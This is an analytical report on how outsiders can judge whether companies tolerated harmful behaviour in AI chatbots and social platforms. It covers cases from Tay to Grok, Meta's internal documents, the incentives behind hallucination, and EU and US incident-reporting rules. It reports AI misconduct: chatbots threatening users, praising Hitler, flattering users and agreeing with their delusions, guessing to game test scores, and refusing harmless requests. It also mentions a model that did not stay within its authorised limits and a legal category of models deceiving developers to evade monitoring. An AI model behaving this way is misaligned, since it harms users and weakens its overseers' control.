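| Case | Time to first action | Cause the company gave | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | About 16 hours | A coordinated attack by some users | Took the chatbot offline |
| Bing chat, 2023 | 10 days | Long conversations confused the model | Limited the length of conversations |
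| Gemini images, 2024 | About 3 weeks | Tuning for variety went too far, and the model became too cautious | Switched off images of people |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | 3 days from the start of the launch | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal | Edited the system prompt, then restored the March version |
| Grok, May 2025 | A few hours | An "unauthorized" change to the system prompt | Stopped the replies and published the prompts |
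| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | An update brought back old instructions | Disabled the chatbot's replies and removed the instructions |

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from the people who talked to it. It soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. Microsoft deactivated it to make adjustments and then, as BBC's *Tay* reports, withdrew it for the foreseeable future. Marcus writes in *The rise and fall of Microsoft's new Bing* that Tay lasted 16 hours and Meta's science chatbot Galactica lasted three days.

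In February 2024, Google paused its chatbot Gemini's generation of images of people after critics, including Elon Musk, complained that it showed historical figures with the wrong race. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, describes a surge of these complaints. The three weeks in the table are counted from launch, but nobody outside Google knows when its staff first saw the problem. If they noticed it only a few days before the pause, they acted about as fast as OpenAI.

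xAI, Musk's AI company, had to correct its chatbot Grok several times in 2025. In May, Grok started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball or taxes. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this ended within a few hours, although xAI took more than a day to explain it. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relays xAI's account that the faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and that staff observed the bad replies the next morning. Sixteen hours after the update would be about 3 p.m., so xAI stopped the replies on the day it first saw them.

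Bing is the most useful comparison, because a similar behaviour had appeared earlier without attracting much attention. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that its name was Sydney, and the newspaper put the story on its front page. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, explains that the chatbot could depart from "our designed tone" in conversations of 15 or more questions. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day.

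On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told him he was "irrelevant and doomed" and that nobody would believe him if he reported it. In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) could not verify the replies, but they resemble those that later became famous. Another forum user wrote that the bot needed to be "removed or fixed completely". According to Semafor, the customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the chatbot was.

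This contrast suggests that publicity prompted Microsoft to act, but it does not prove that Microsoft had tolerated the behaviour. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of web services, first claimed that nobody had complained during a year of testing, and later admitted that his team had missed some cases. If the complaint never reached anyone who could change the chatbot, publicity may have worked by informing Microsoft's managers, who might have acted just as fast on a private warning. The earlier chatbot also used older models, so Microsoft may have expected the new one to behave better.

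Five days after its previous post, Microsoft raised the limits to six questions per conversation and 60 a day, saying in *The new Bing and Edge* that many users wanted longer conversations. Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* reports that the limits had reached 10 and 120 by March. Raising them means that Microsoft weighed the rudeness against what users wanted and decided that a small risk was worth taking. It does not mean that Microsoft had come to accept the rudeness, since it had presented the first limits as a way to deal with a confused model.

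### How much a quick removal proves

A short calculation shows why publicity matters so much. Suppose an outsider initially thinks an operator is as likely to accept a behaviour as not to want it, where accepting it means being happy to leave it in place if nobody objects. The outsider then sees the operator remove the behaviour within a week.

If there has been no publicity, the chance of such a quick removal might be 0.4 for an operator that does not want the behaviour, since even that operator may take longer to notice the problem or find a fix. For an operator that accepts the behaviour, the chance might be 0.02. The *likelihood ratio* is the first number divided by the second, which is 20. Even odds become 20 to 1, so the outsider should be about 95 percent confident that the behaviour was unwanted.

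With public outrage, both kinds of operator are more likely to act. The chance might rise to 0.6 for the one that doesn't want the behaviour, and to 0.3 for the one that would have been happy to keep it. The likelihood ratio is now only 2:

| | Quick removal if unwanted | Quick removal if accepted | Likelihood ratio | Chance it was unwanted, starting from 50% | Chance it was unwanted, starting from 20% |
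|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No publicity | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 95% | 83% |
| Public outrage | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 67% | 33% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. But outrage will usually reduce the ratio, because it influences an indifferent operator much more than one that would have acted anyway. An outsider who starts out suspicious, seeing only a 20 percent chance that the operator had not accepted the behaviour, should still think it probably had, even after a quick removal.

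All six cases in the table belong in the row for public outrage, partly because outsiders mostly hear about bad behaviour through complaints. If an operator's own staff find a pattern and remove it quietly, there may be no news report or apology. The removals that would be the best evidence of operators' intentions are therefore the ones the public is least likely to see. An investigator with access to a company's records could look for them by comparing how quickly the company fixed problems that had become public with how quickly it fixed similar ones that had not.

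Slow removal is weaker evidence that an operator accepts a behaviour than rapid removal is that it doesn't. Without publicity, the operator in the example fails to act within a week with a probability of 0.6 if it doesn't want the behaviour and 0.98 if it accepts it. If both were equally likely beforehand, a week without a fix lowers the chance that the behaviour was unwanted only from 50 to 38 percent. Many months without a fix can add up to strong evidence of acceptance, as with the shop's lost refunds.

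### Repairs, money and legal risk

How fast an operator acts also depends on what it can go back to. OpenAI had the March version of GPT-4o ready and still needed about 24 hours to switch to it safely. A line in a system prompt takes much less time to change. Microsoft had a harder problem with Bing, because the earlier version it had tested in India had apparently been rude as well.

A difficult repair weakens the evidence from a delay much more than the evidence from a quick removal. Suppose the difficulty makes a quick removal without publicity four times less likely for both operators, so that the chances fall to 0.1 for the operator that did not want the behaviour and 0.005 for the other. The likelihood ratio is still 20, so a quick removal remains strong evidence that the behaviour was unwanted. But failing to act within a week now has a probability of 0.9 for the first operator and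 0.995 for the second, so a delay lowers the probability that the behaviour was unwanted only from 50 to 47 percent.

Revenue also affects both operators, but mostly the one that accepts the behaviour. A company that gives up income to remove something provides better evidence of its intentions than one that loses nothing. HH seemed to make people return to ChatGPT more often, so withdrawing it could have lost OpenAI income. But OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update, and keeping it might have driven some of them away. OpenAI did face pressure to keep people coming back. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo whose goals included 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

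Legal risk can make even an indifferent operator act quickly. A company that does not care what its chatbot says may still remove praise of Hitler, which is a crime in some countries, or retire a product that has drawn lawsuits. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. These may have contributed to its decision to retire GPT-4o a few months later, although the company cited only low use and better replacements.

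OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 come closer to the case without publicity, because customers had not yet encountered the behaviour involved. In August, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

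No users were complaining about GPT-6.1 Astra, and delaying a new flagship model is expensive, so this decision is better evidence that OpenAI disliked the behaviour than the GPT-4o rollback was. But OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and politicians and journalists were watching the company closely. Another scandal might have harmed it more than a missed release.

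### An unwanted result with a chosen cause

After most of these withdrawals, the company said that it had not intended what happened. Raghavan (2024) wrote this about Google's images in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, and Microsoft and OpenAI made similar statements about Bing and ChatGPT. A quick removal can support the claim that the company did not intend the output, but the company may still have chosen what caused it.

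Google, for example, had deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Raghavan explains that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning failed to make an exception for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. Google did not want false history, but it resulted from the way Google had pursued variety. Raghavan also says that the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended and refused harmless requests. This caution looks more like an emergent pattern, since he does not trace it to any decision.

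The cause of Grok's offensive posts in July 2025 is more disputed. xAI's staff experimented with Grok's instructions to find which lines were responsible. The lines they found included one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people and another telling it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, an update had restored these old instructions by mistake. However, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that only days earlier the company had openly told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

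Even if the old lines returned by accident, xAI was deliberately giving its chatbot a similar instruction. It very probably did not want Grok to praise Hitler, and it disabled the replies within 16 hours, which fits that. But a reasonable person could have expected some offensive answers from a chatbot with such instructions, especially one that copied the tone of the posts around it. Alex Mahadevan, an expert on AI at the Poynter Institute, made the same point to Czopek, comparing the instruction to a dial for political incorrectness.

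The episode in May raises a different difficulty, because someone at xAI apparently did want the output, at least in some form. xAI said that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, and that the company had not intended this. xAI removed the instruction within hours, which is evidence of what the people in charge wanted once they knew about it, but not of what the person who wrote it had wanted.

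In a similar incident earlier, in February, users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, and that the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI blamed an unauthorised change both times. The reversal in February left a cause in place, since an employee could apparently still alter the prompt without approval. xAI announced measures to prevent unreviewed changes only after the incident in May, although the one in February had made another such change foreseeable.

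OpenAI also chose several of the things that made GPT-4o sycophantic. It added a signal from users' clicks, preferred the version that people returned to most, and launched it despite its testers' doubts. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy before launching a model and to let personality problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. Keeping this promise would sometimes mean holding back a version that users like. That would be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the rollback, because it would have to decide before anyone outside the company had complained.

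## Patterns that operators knew about and left in place

Some patterns have continued for years after the operator's own staff documented them. Outsiders usually learn of these patterns through leaks and lawsuits, which are most likely to expose the most damaging documents, so the known cases can't show how often operators leave a harmful pattern in place. But they often show what the people in charge knew, what the operator would have lost by making a change, and how it explained its decision.

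### Conduct that Meta permitted in writing

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot answers the company considered acceptable. The standards allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed the chatbots to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist.

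Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and deleted the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Deleting the passages took almost no work, although getting the chatbots to obey stricter rules takes more.

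Stone's explanation is possible, because people who approve a 200-page document may not read every example in it. The document also doesn't prove that Meta wanted its chatbots to flirt with children, because it permitted this but didn't tell them to do it. But a company that permits a behaviour in writing can't call it a surprise when it happens. Written permission also makes an investigator's work easier, because she can ask who read the passage before approving it instead of inferring acceptance from months of inaction.

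### What Facebook knew about its ranking

In January 2018 Facebook (now Meta) changed how it ranked posts in people's feeds to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that posts from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being (Columbia Journalism Review, 2021). He said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

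Facebook's ranking gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare without comment and 30 for a substantial comment, before adjusting for how close the people interacting were. A holiday photo with 100 likes would score 100, while a post with ten likes and ten long, furious comments would score 310. CNN quotes a question from an internal note about how staff could choose such weights rigorously in little more than a month. Facebook told CNN that it had done significant research and tested various versions before launch.

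Facebook's researchers later warned that the change was making content on the platform angrier. According to passages from the Wall Street Journal's investigation that Political Wire (2021) reproduces, publishers and political parties had shifted towards outrage because it drew comments, and misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In a 2019 internal report, researchers said parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India had complained that the new ranking forced them to be more negative.

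Staff proposed fixes, and Facebook adopted some for political and health posts. But Zuckerberg resisted others because he worried they might reduce engagement (Newser, *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, summarising The Wall Street Journal, 2021).

In a 2020 experiment, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Staff trained a program to predict which posts users would call bad and move them down the feed. People then saw fewer of those posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the bad posts in view but did not reduce visits, and the company approved it.

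This is unusually close to an experiment on the third condition of the retention test, whether the operator would have removed the pattern if it had brought no benefit. Facebook did not adopt the stronger fix when it reduced visits, but accepted a weaker one that did not reduce them. Keeping those visits is therefore the best explanation for why Facebook left the remaining bad posts where they were, although staff may also have worried about demoting harmless posts by mistake.

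An internal presentation in 2018 warned Facebook executives that the company's recommendations stoked division. The Verge's *Facebook reportedly ignored its own research showing algorithms divided users* gives two reasons why the company did little about it: changes might have reduced engagement, and they might have affected conservatives disproportionately. The second reason could have kept the pattern in place even if Facebook had earned nothing from users' anger.

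Facebook said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation in general, but the researchers had made the narrower claim that the change rewarded angry posts. The company could have acted on that claim without working out what divides a country.

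Facebook wanted comments, and many of the comments it got were angry. There is no evidence in this record that anyone at the company set out to make people angry. But as with the online shop's lost refunds, what benefited the company was partly what did the harm, so it is hard to call the anger a mere side effect once the researchers had reported it.

### The K.G.M. verdict and what Meta knew

K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube was the first case about social media addiction to reach an American jury. The plaintiff, a young woman called Kaley, had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively from childhood and suffered from depression and anxiety. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters, rather than other users' posts.

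This choice mattered because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. As Hilbert explains, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the law covers decisions about publication but not about design.

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). It awarded Kaley 3 million dollars in compensation and another 3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). To award punitive damages, the jury had to find that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

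In June, Kuhl refused to order a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley regardless of the content. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), from Kaley's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, also quotes Kuhl as finding evidence of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of young users. That phrase describes something like recklessness rather than a wish for users to become depressed.

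Meta had appealed by July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), and Google said it would too. Google also argues that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

A separate federal case, brought by 29 states, has made more of Meta's internal documents public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a 2019 presentation saying that addiction was common on Instagram, especially among older teenage girls. Zuckerberg received e-mails about problematic use that year. He agreed under oath that Meta knew such use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

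One document goes further, saying that teenagers are sensitive to the pleasant effects of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards, and that this "presents opportunities for us". If product managers acted on this, the teenagers' difficulty in stopping was a means of keeping them on Instagram and not only a side effect. The judge did not determine whether anyone had acted on it, because she was deciding whether the states had enough evidence for a trial.

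Meta offered tools to limit use, including a reminder called "Take a Break". At trial, the states produced an internal document showing that 1.8 percent of teenagers used it, according to The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). Another document suggested that such tools served as "proof points" but did little to change behaviour. An operator deserves little credit for continuing to offer a remedy that it knows hardly anyone uses.

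Meta denies the states' allegations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026), it argues that social media addiction cannot be the basis of a claim because the standard psychiatric diagnostic manual does not list it, and that there is as much evidence of benefit as of harm for older adolescents. The judge was not persuaded that the missing diagnosis settled the matter, because people can use an app compulsively and to their detriment even if psychiatrists have no name for it.

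Reducing compulsive use would have left Meta with less attention to sell to advertisers. But in a 2023 presentation, Meta noted that teenagers who said Instagram interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete it. The company therefore had a commercial reason to reduce the problem, although the time other teenagers spent on the app may have outweighed it.

In August 2026, in the second week of the trial, Meta agreed to pay the states up to 17 billion dollars over ten years, subject to the court's approval. It also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which would fall to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accepted similar terms. Meta's chief legal officer said success depended on those rivals following its lead, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). One drawback of acting alone is that teenagers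 who reach their limit on Instagram can move to another app. This makes the delay easier to understand, but it also implies that Meta could have made these changes earlier if it had accepted such drawbacks.

### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent is roughly 1.2 million people.

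OpenAI said that emotional distress exists in every society, so some of ChatGPT's many users will experience it. This is true, but OpenAI still controls how ChatGPT answers them. The company said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve the model's answers. It had also widened access to crisis hotlines, begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks.

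OpenAI tested the updated model on conversations it had deliberately chosen to be difficult. It judged 91 percent of the answers about suicide and self-harm acceptable, compared with 77 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. For psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the share rose from 27 to 92 percent. Because the test cases were unusually hard, the remaining 9 percent is not an estimate of how many of the 1.2 million people receive a bad answer. The old scores also don't show that OpenAI knew about these failures when it launched GPT-5, since it developed the standards for judging them as part of the same work.

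Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or promised regular updates, and that the company warned that later figures might not be comparable. These gaps are serious because if next year's percentage is lower, outsiders won't know whether fewer people received harmful answers or OpenAI changed how it counts.

Independent evidence suggests that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had a language model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas and graded ChatGPT's replies. After adjusting for severity, they found about three times as much harmful behaviour per reply from GPT-4o as from GPT-5 in the ordinary chat interface. GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely challenged them. Two human graders agreed only moderately about individual replies, and a comparison of two models can't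 isolate the effect of the October measures.

A stricter chatbot may also be less popular, as the head of ChatGPT had warned staff that month. But OpenAI measured the problem, published its estimates and changed the model, so this case is weaker evidence that a company accepted a problem than Facebook's rejection of a fix.

### Why models still make things up

Language models have always invented some facts, sources and quotations, and every major developer knows it. This behaviour may persist mainly because it is hard to remove. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives a two-part explanation.

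The first part concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. A model can learn spelling because the same rules appear again and again, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from a rule. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers predict that the model will get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong.

The second part concerns how developers train and test models afterwards. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of guessing correctly, a guess earns *p* points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

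The researchers suggest stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 40 percent sure would then earn 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average by guessing, so it would score higher by declining to answer. Guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent sure.

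OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini first, although it makes nearly three times as many errors. The incentive remained after OpenAI described it. In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave more right answers than its rivals on a hard test of knowledge. But when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88 percent of the time instead of declining to answer. Developers have since released newer models, and error rates on deliberately hard questions overstate how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

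OpenAI's explanation excuses only part of the behaviour. Nobody has found a way to give a model every fact, so some ignorance is unavoidable. But the researchers point out that a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. A developer can train its models to do so more often, even if the public rankings keep the same scoring method. Its models would then rank lower, and more users would get no answer, including some whom a guess would have helped.

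### How the abnormal becomes routine

An operator can also come to accept a pattern without deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design was meant to keep hot gas from ever reaching the rings, but after a flight in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, noted that a second ring sat behind it, and approved the next flight. When that flight came back safely, the decision looked right. The engineers came to expect erosion, and they began to ask only whether the latest damage was worse than they had seen before.

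Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly noticed a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and flew again. She called this the *normalisation of deviance*, because people gradually come to treat departures from the standard as normal. On the evening before the disaster, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius). But they couldn't prove that cold weather caused the damage, and their managers withdrew the advice after NASA challenged it.

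Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Her account doesn't fit everyone involved. Six months before the launch, an engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo that a failed joint could cost lives. Normalisation can therefore explain why an organisation carried on even though some of its members could see the danger.

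A variant of the refund example shows how each step can look reasonable. Suppose a shop loses 300 refunds in its first month and the number rises by 5 percent a month. Its managers investigate only when the number is more than 10 percent higher than the month before. After 23 months the shop is losing over 900 refunds a month, and nobody has investigated. If the managers had compared each figure with the first month's, they would have investigated after two months.

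Nobody at this shop ever decided that 900 lost refunds were acceptable, so it would be misleading to say that the shop designed its losses. Each manager accepted a small increase over a figure that a colleague had already accepted. But the losses weren't accidental either, since the managers saw every figure and could have acted on any of them. The retention test doesn't help much, because it relies on the reason someone kept the pattern, and here no one considered the whole pattern. Blame depends more on who chose the monthly comparison and whether anyone looked at the full series.

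People can also come to see a number as normal if it stays the same. By month 7 of the original example, a new manager might assume the 900 on the dashboard was the usual figure and look into it only if it rose.

### Four reasons a pattern stays

These cases suggest four explanations for a known pattern that stays in place, each of which would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | What an investigator would find | Closest case | In what sense the pattern is designed |
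|---|---|---|---|
| Written permission | A rule that allows the conduct, and the names of those who approved it | Meta's chatbot standards | Someone specified what was allowed, though not necessarily what was wanted |
| Knowing trade-off | A workable fix, an estimate of its cost, and a decision to avoid that cost | Facebook's ranking after 2018 | Someone knowingly kept it |
| Gradual acceptance | Many small approvals, but none that covers the total | The shuttle's damaged seals | People knowingly kept each step, but nobody chose the result |
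| Unsolved problem | Repeated attempts at a fix that fail or only partly work | Fabricated answers | Design choices produced it, but nobody knows how to remove it completely |

Compulsive use of Instagram is harder to classify. The finding of conscious disregard in K.G.M. suggests a trade-off, but Meta's managers might also have responded to each worrying study with another modest tool until a high level of compulsive use seemed normal to them. A document that weighed the benefit of a stronger limit against the lost advertising income would be evidence of a trade-off, while studies that compared each year's figures only with the previous year's would suggest gradual acceptance.

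Among the AI cases, OpenAI's return to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o looks most like gradual acceptance, because that version's flattery seemed acceptable compared with the April update's. The distress in ChatGPT conversations counts mostly as an unsolved problem, as long as OpenAI keeps working on ChatGPT's answers and can show that they are improving.

The right explanation for a behaviour can change even if the behaviour doesn't. Fabrication was an unsolved problem when developers did not know why their models made things up. If a developer can now train a model to admit uncertainty but still rewards guessing because guessing raises test scores, the model's fabrication is the result of a trade-off.

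## What AI incident rules say about known and recurring behaviour

Regulators could learn about tolerated patterns sooner from mandatory incident reports than from leaks and lawsuits. None of the main AI laws exempts a behaviour from reporting because the operator already knows about it. But they generally require a report only after severe harm, so a milder harm can recur for years without the operator having to report it.

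### Which rules apply now

Two of the main incident-reporting duties in force in October 2026 are the European Union AI Act's, which applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and California's, which applies to developers of similar models.

The AI Act also contains a broader duty for *high-risk* AI systems. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

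| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | December 2027 or August 2028 |
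| EU AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the reporting template | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
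| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | January 2027 |

In all three American states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### A second death from the same fault

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a *serious incident* as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms listed for Article 73. Under *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name must report "any" serious incident, even if it has reported the cause before.

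Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls gives too low a priority to people who speak very quietly, and one of them dies. The system's supplier must report the death within ten days of learning of it. If another quiet caller dies a month later, the supplier must report again, even if its engineers have been working on the fault since the first death.

But hundreds of other quiet callers may have waited too long and come to no serious harm. The company does not have to report those calls, so the authority would learn about two deaths but not necessarily how often the system makes the mistake.

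Breaches of fundamental rights are different because repetition can make them reportable. Article 3(49) does not require such a breach to be "serious", but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit reporting to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. A single misidentification would presumably not qualify.

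The draft doesn't specify how many people a large-scale breach must affect. A supplier has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, so one that sees its misidentification rate rise slowly can keep arguing that no serious incident has occurred yet. If it compares each month's rate only with the previous month's, it might never notice when it should report.

### Behaviour that matches the design

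The AI Act doesn't define the standalone term "incident". In its draft, the Commission describes one as a "not planned/programmed deviation" in performance. It describes a malfunction as the failure of a function to perform as intended, or of a system to achieve the performance stated in its technical documentation. A company could use these descriptions to argue that it need not report a fault it has documented.

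For example, the documentation for the emergency-call system might state that it ranks 2 percent of urgent calls too low. If the system handles 50,000 urgent calls a year, it will rank about 1,000 too low while performing as documented. After a death, the supplier could say that the system neither malfunctioned nor deviated from its planned performance.

This argument is weak. The system is meant to put urgent calls first, so it is not performing as intended when it fails to do so, even if the supplier knew how often it would fail. The Commission lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents and malfunctions without excluding documented ones. Another of its examples is a system that allocates electricity using a proxy for household income, and so systematically cuts power to low-income areas. The Commission treats this result as a possible serious incident, even though the system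 may be doing just what its engineers programmed it to do.

The word "planned" is a bigger problem when an operator has tolerated a pattern of behaviour. Nobody planned the pattern at launch, but once a manager has reviewed it and decided to keep it, a lawyer could argue that it is now part of the plan and no longer a deviation. A company that knowingly kept a fault would then have less to report than one that was surprised by it.

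People who call every tolerated behaviour "designed" usually want to hold the company responsible. Under incident rules, however, that label would help the company argue that nothing had gone wrong. Regulators can avoid this problem by comparing a system's behaviour with the purpose the company has stated to them and its customers, regardless of what its managers have come to accept.

The same applies to a *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and known weaknesses. If a developer discloses there that a model sometimes invents facts, the disclosure doesn't change whether an invented fact contributed to someone's death, though it may lead readers to regard invented facts as normal.

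The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), takes a different approach to one kind of known behaviour. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, and those for which it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent. A company cannot defend itself by saying it already knew that its system kept producing such images. The ban covers only this material, and it requires companies to prevent it, not to report each occurrence.

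### Updates every four weeks

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of "serious incident", in Article 3(49), applies only to AI systems, so the Commission refers model developers to its guidelines and to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show they are complying. Commitment 9 in the code's safety and security chapter covers incident reporting.

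act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines in the template for these reports. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms, including harm to mental health. It must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

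The updates make this the only one of these laws that clearly keeps a regulator informed about a persistent fault. Suppose a developer reasonably suspects that its chatbot contributed to a suicide by agreeing with a user's delusions. It would have to report the death within ten days and describe its progress every four weeks. It is less clear what would happen if the developer kept the chatbot's agreeable manner because other users liked it. The developer might call the incident resolved even though the behaviour remained.

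The updates also depend on a first report, which a mild fault never triggers. A chatbot that flatters millions would not lead to a report unless the developer linked the flattery to a serious harm. OpenAI's published estimate of suicidal conversations would not have been an incident report either, because it described users' distress, which ChatGPT had not necessarily caused.

### One very large event

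The American laws concern *frontier models*, which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
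3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

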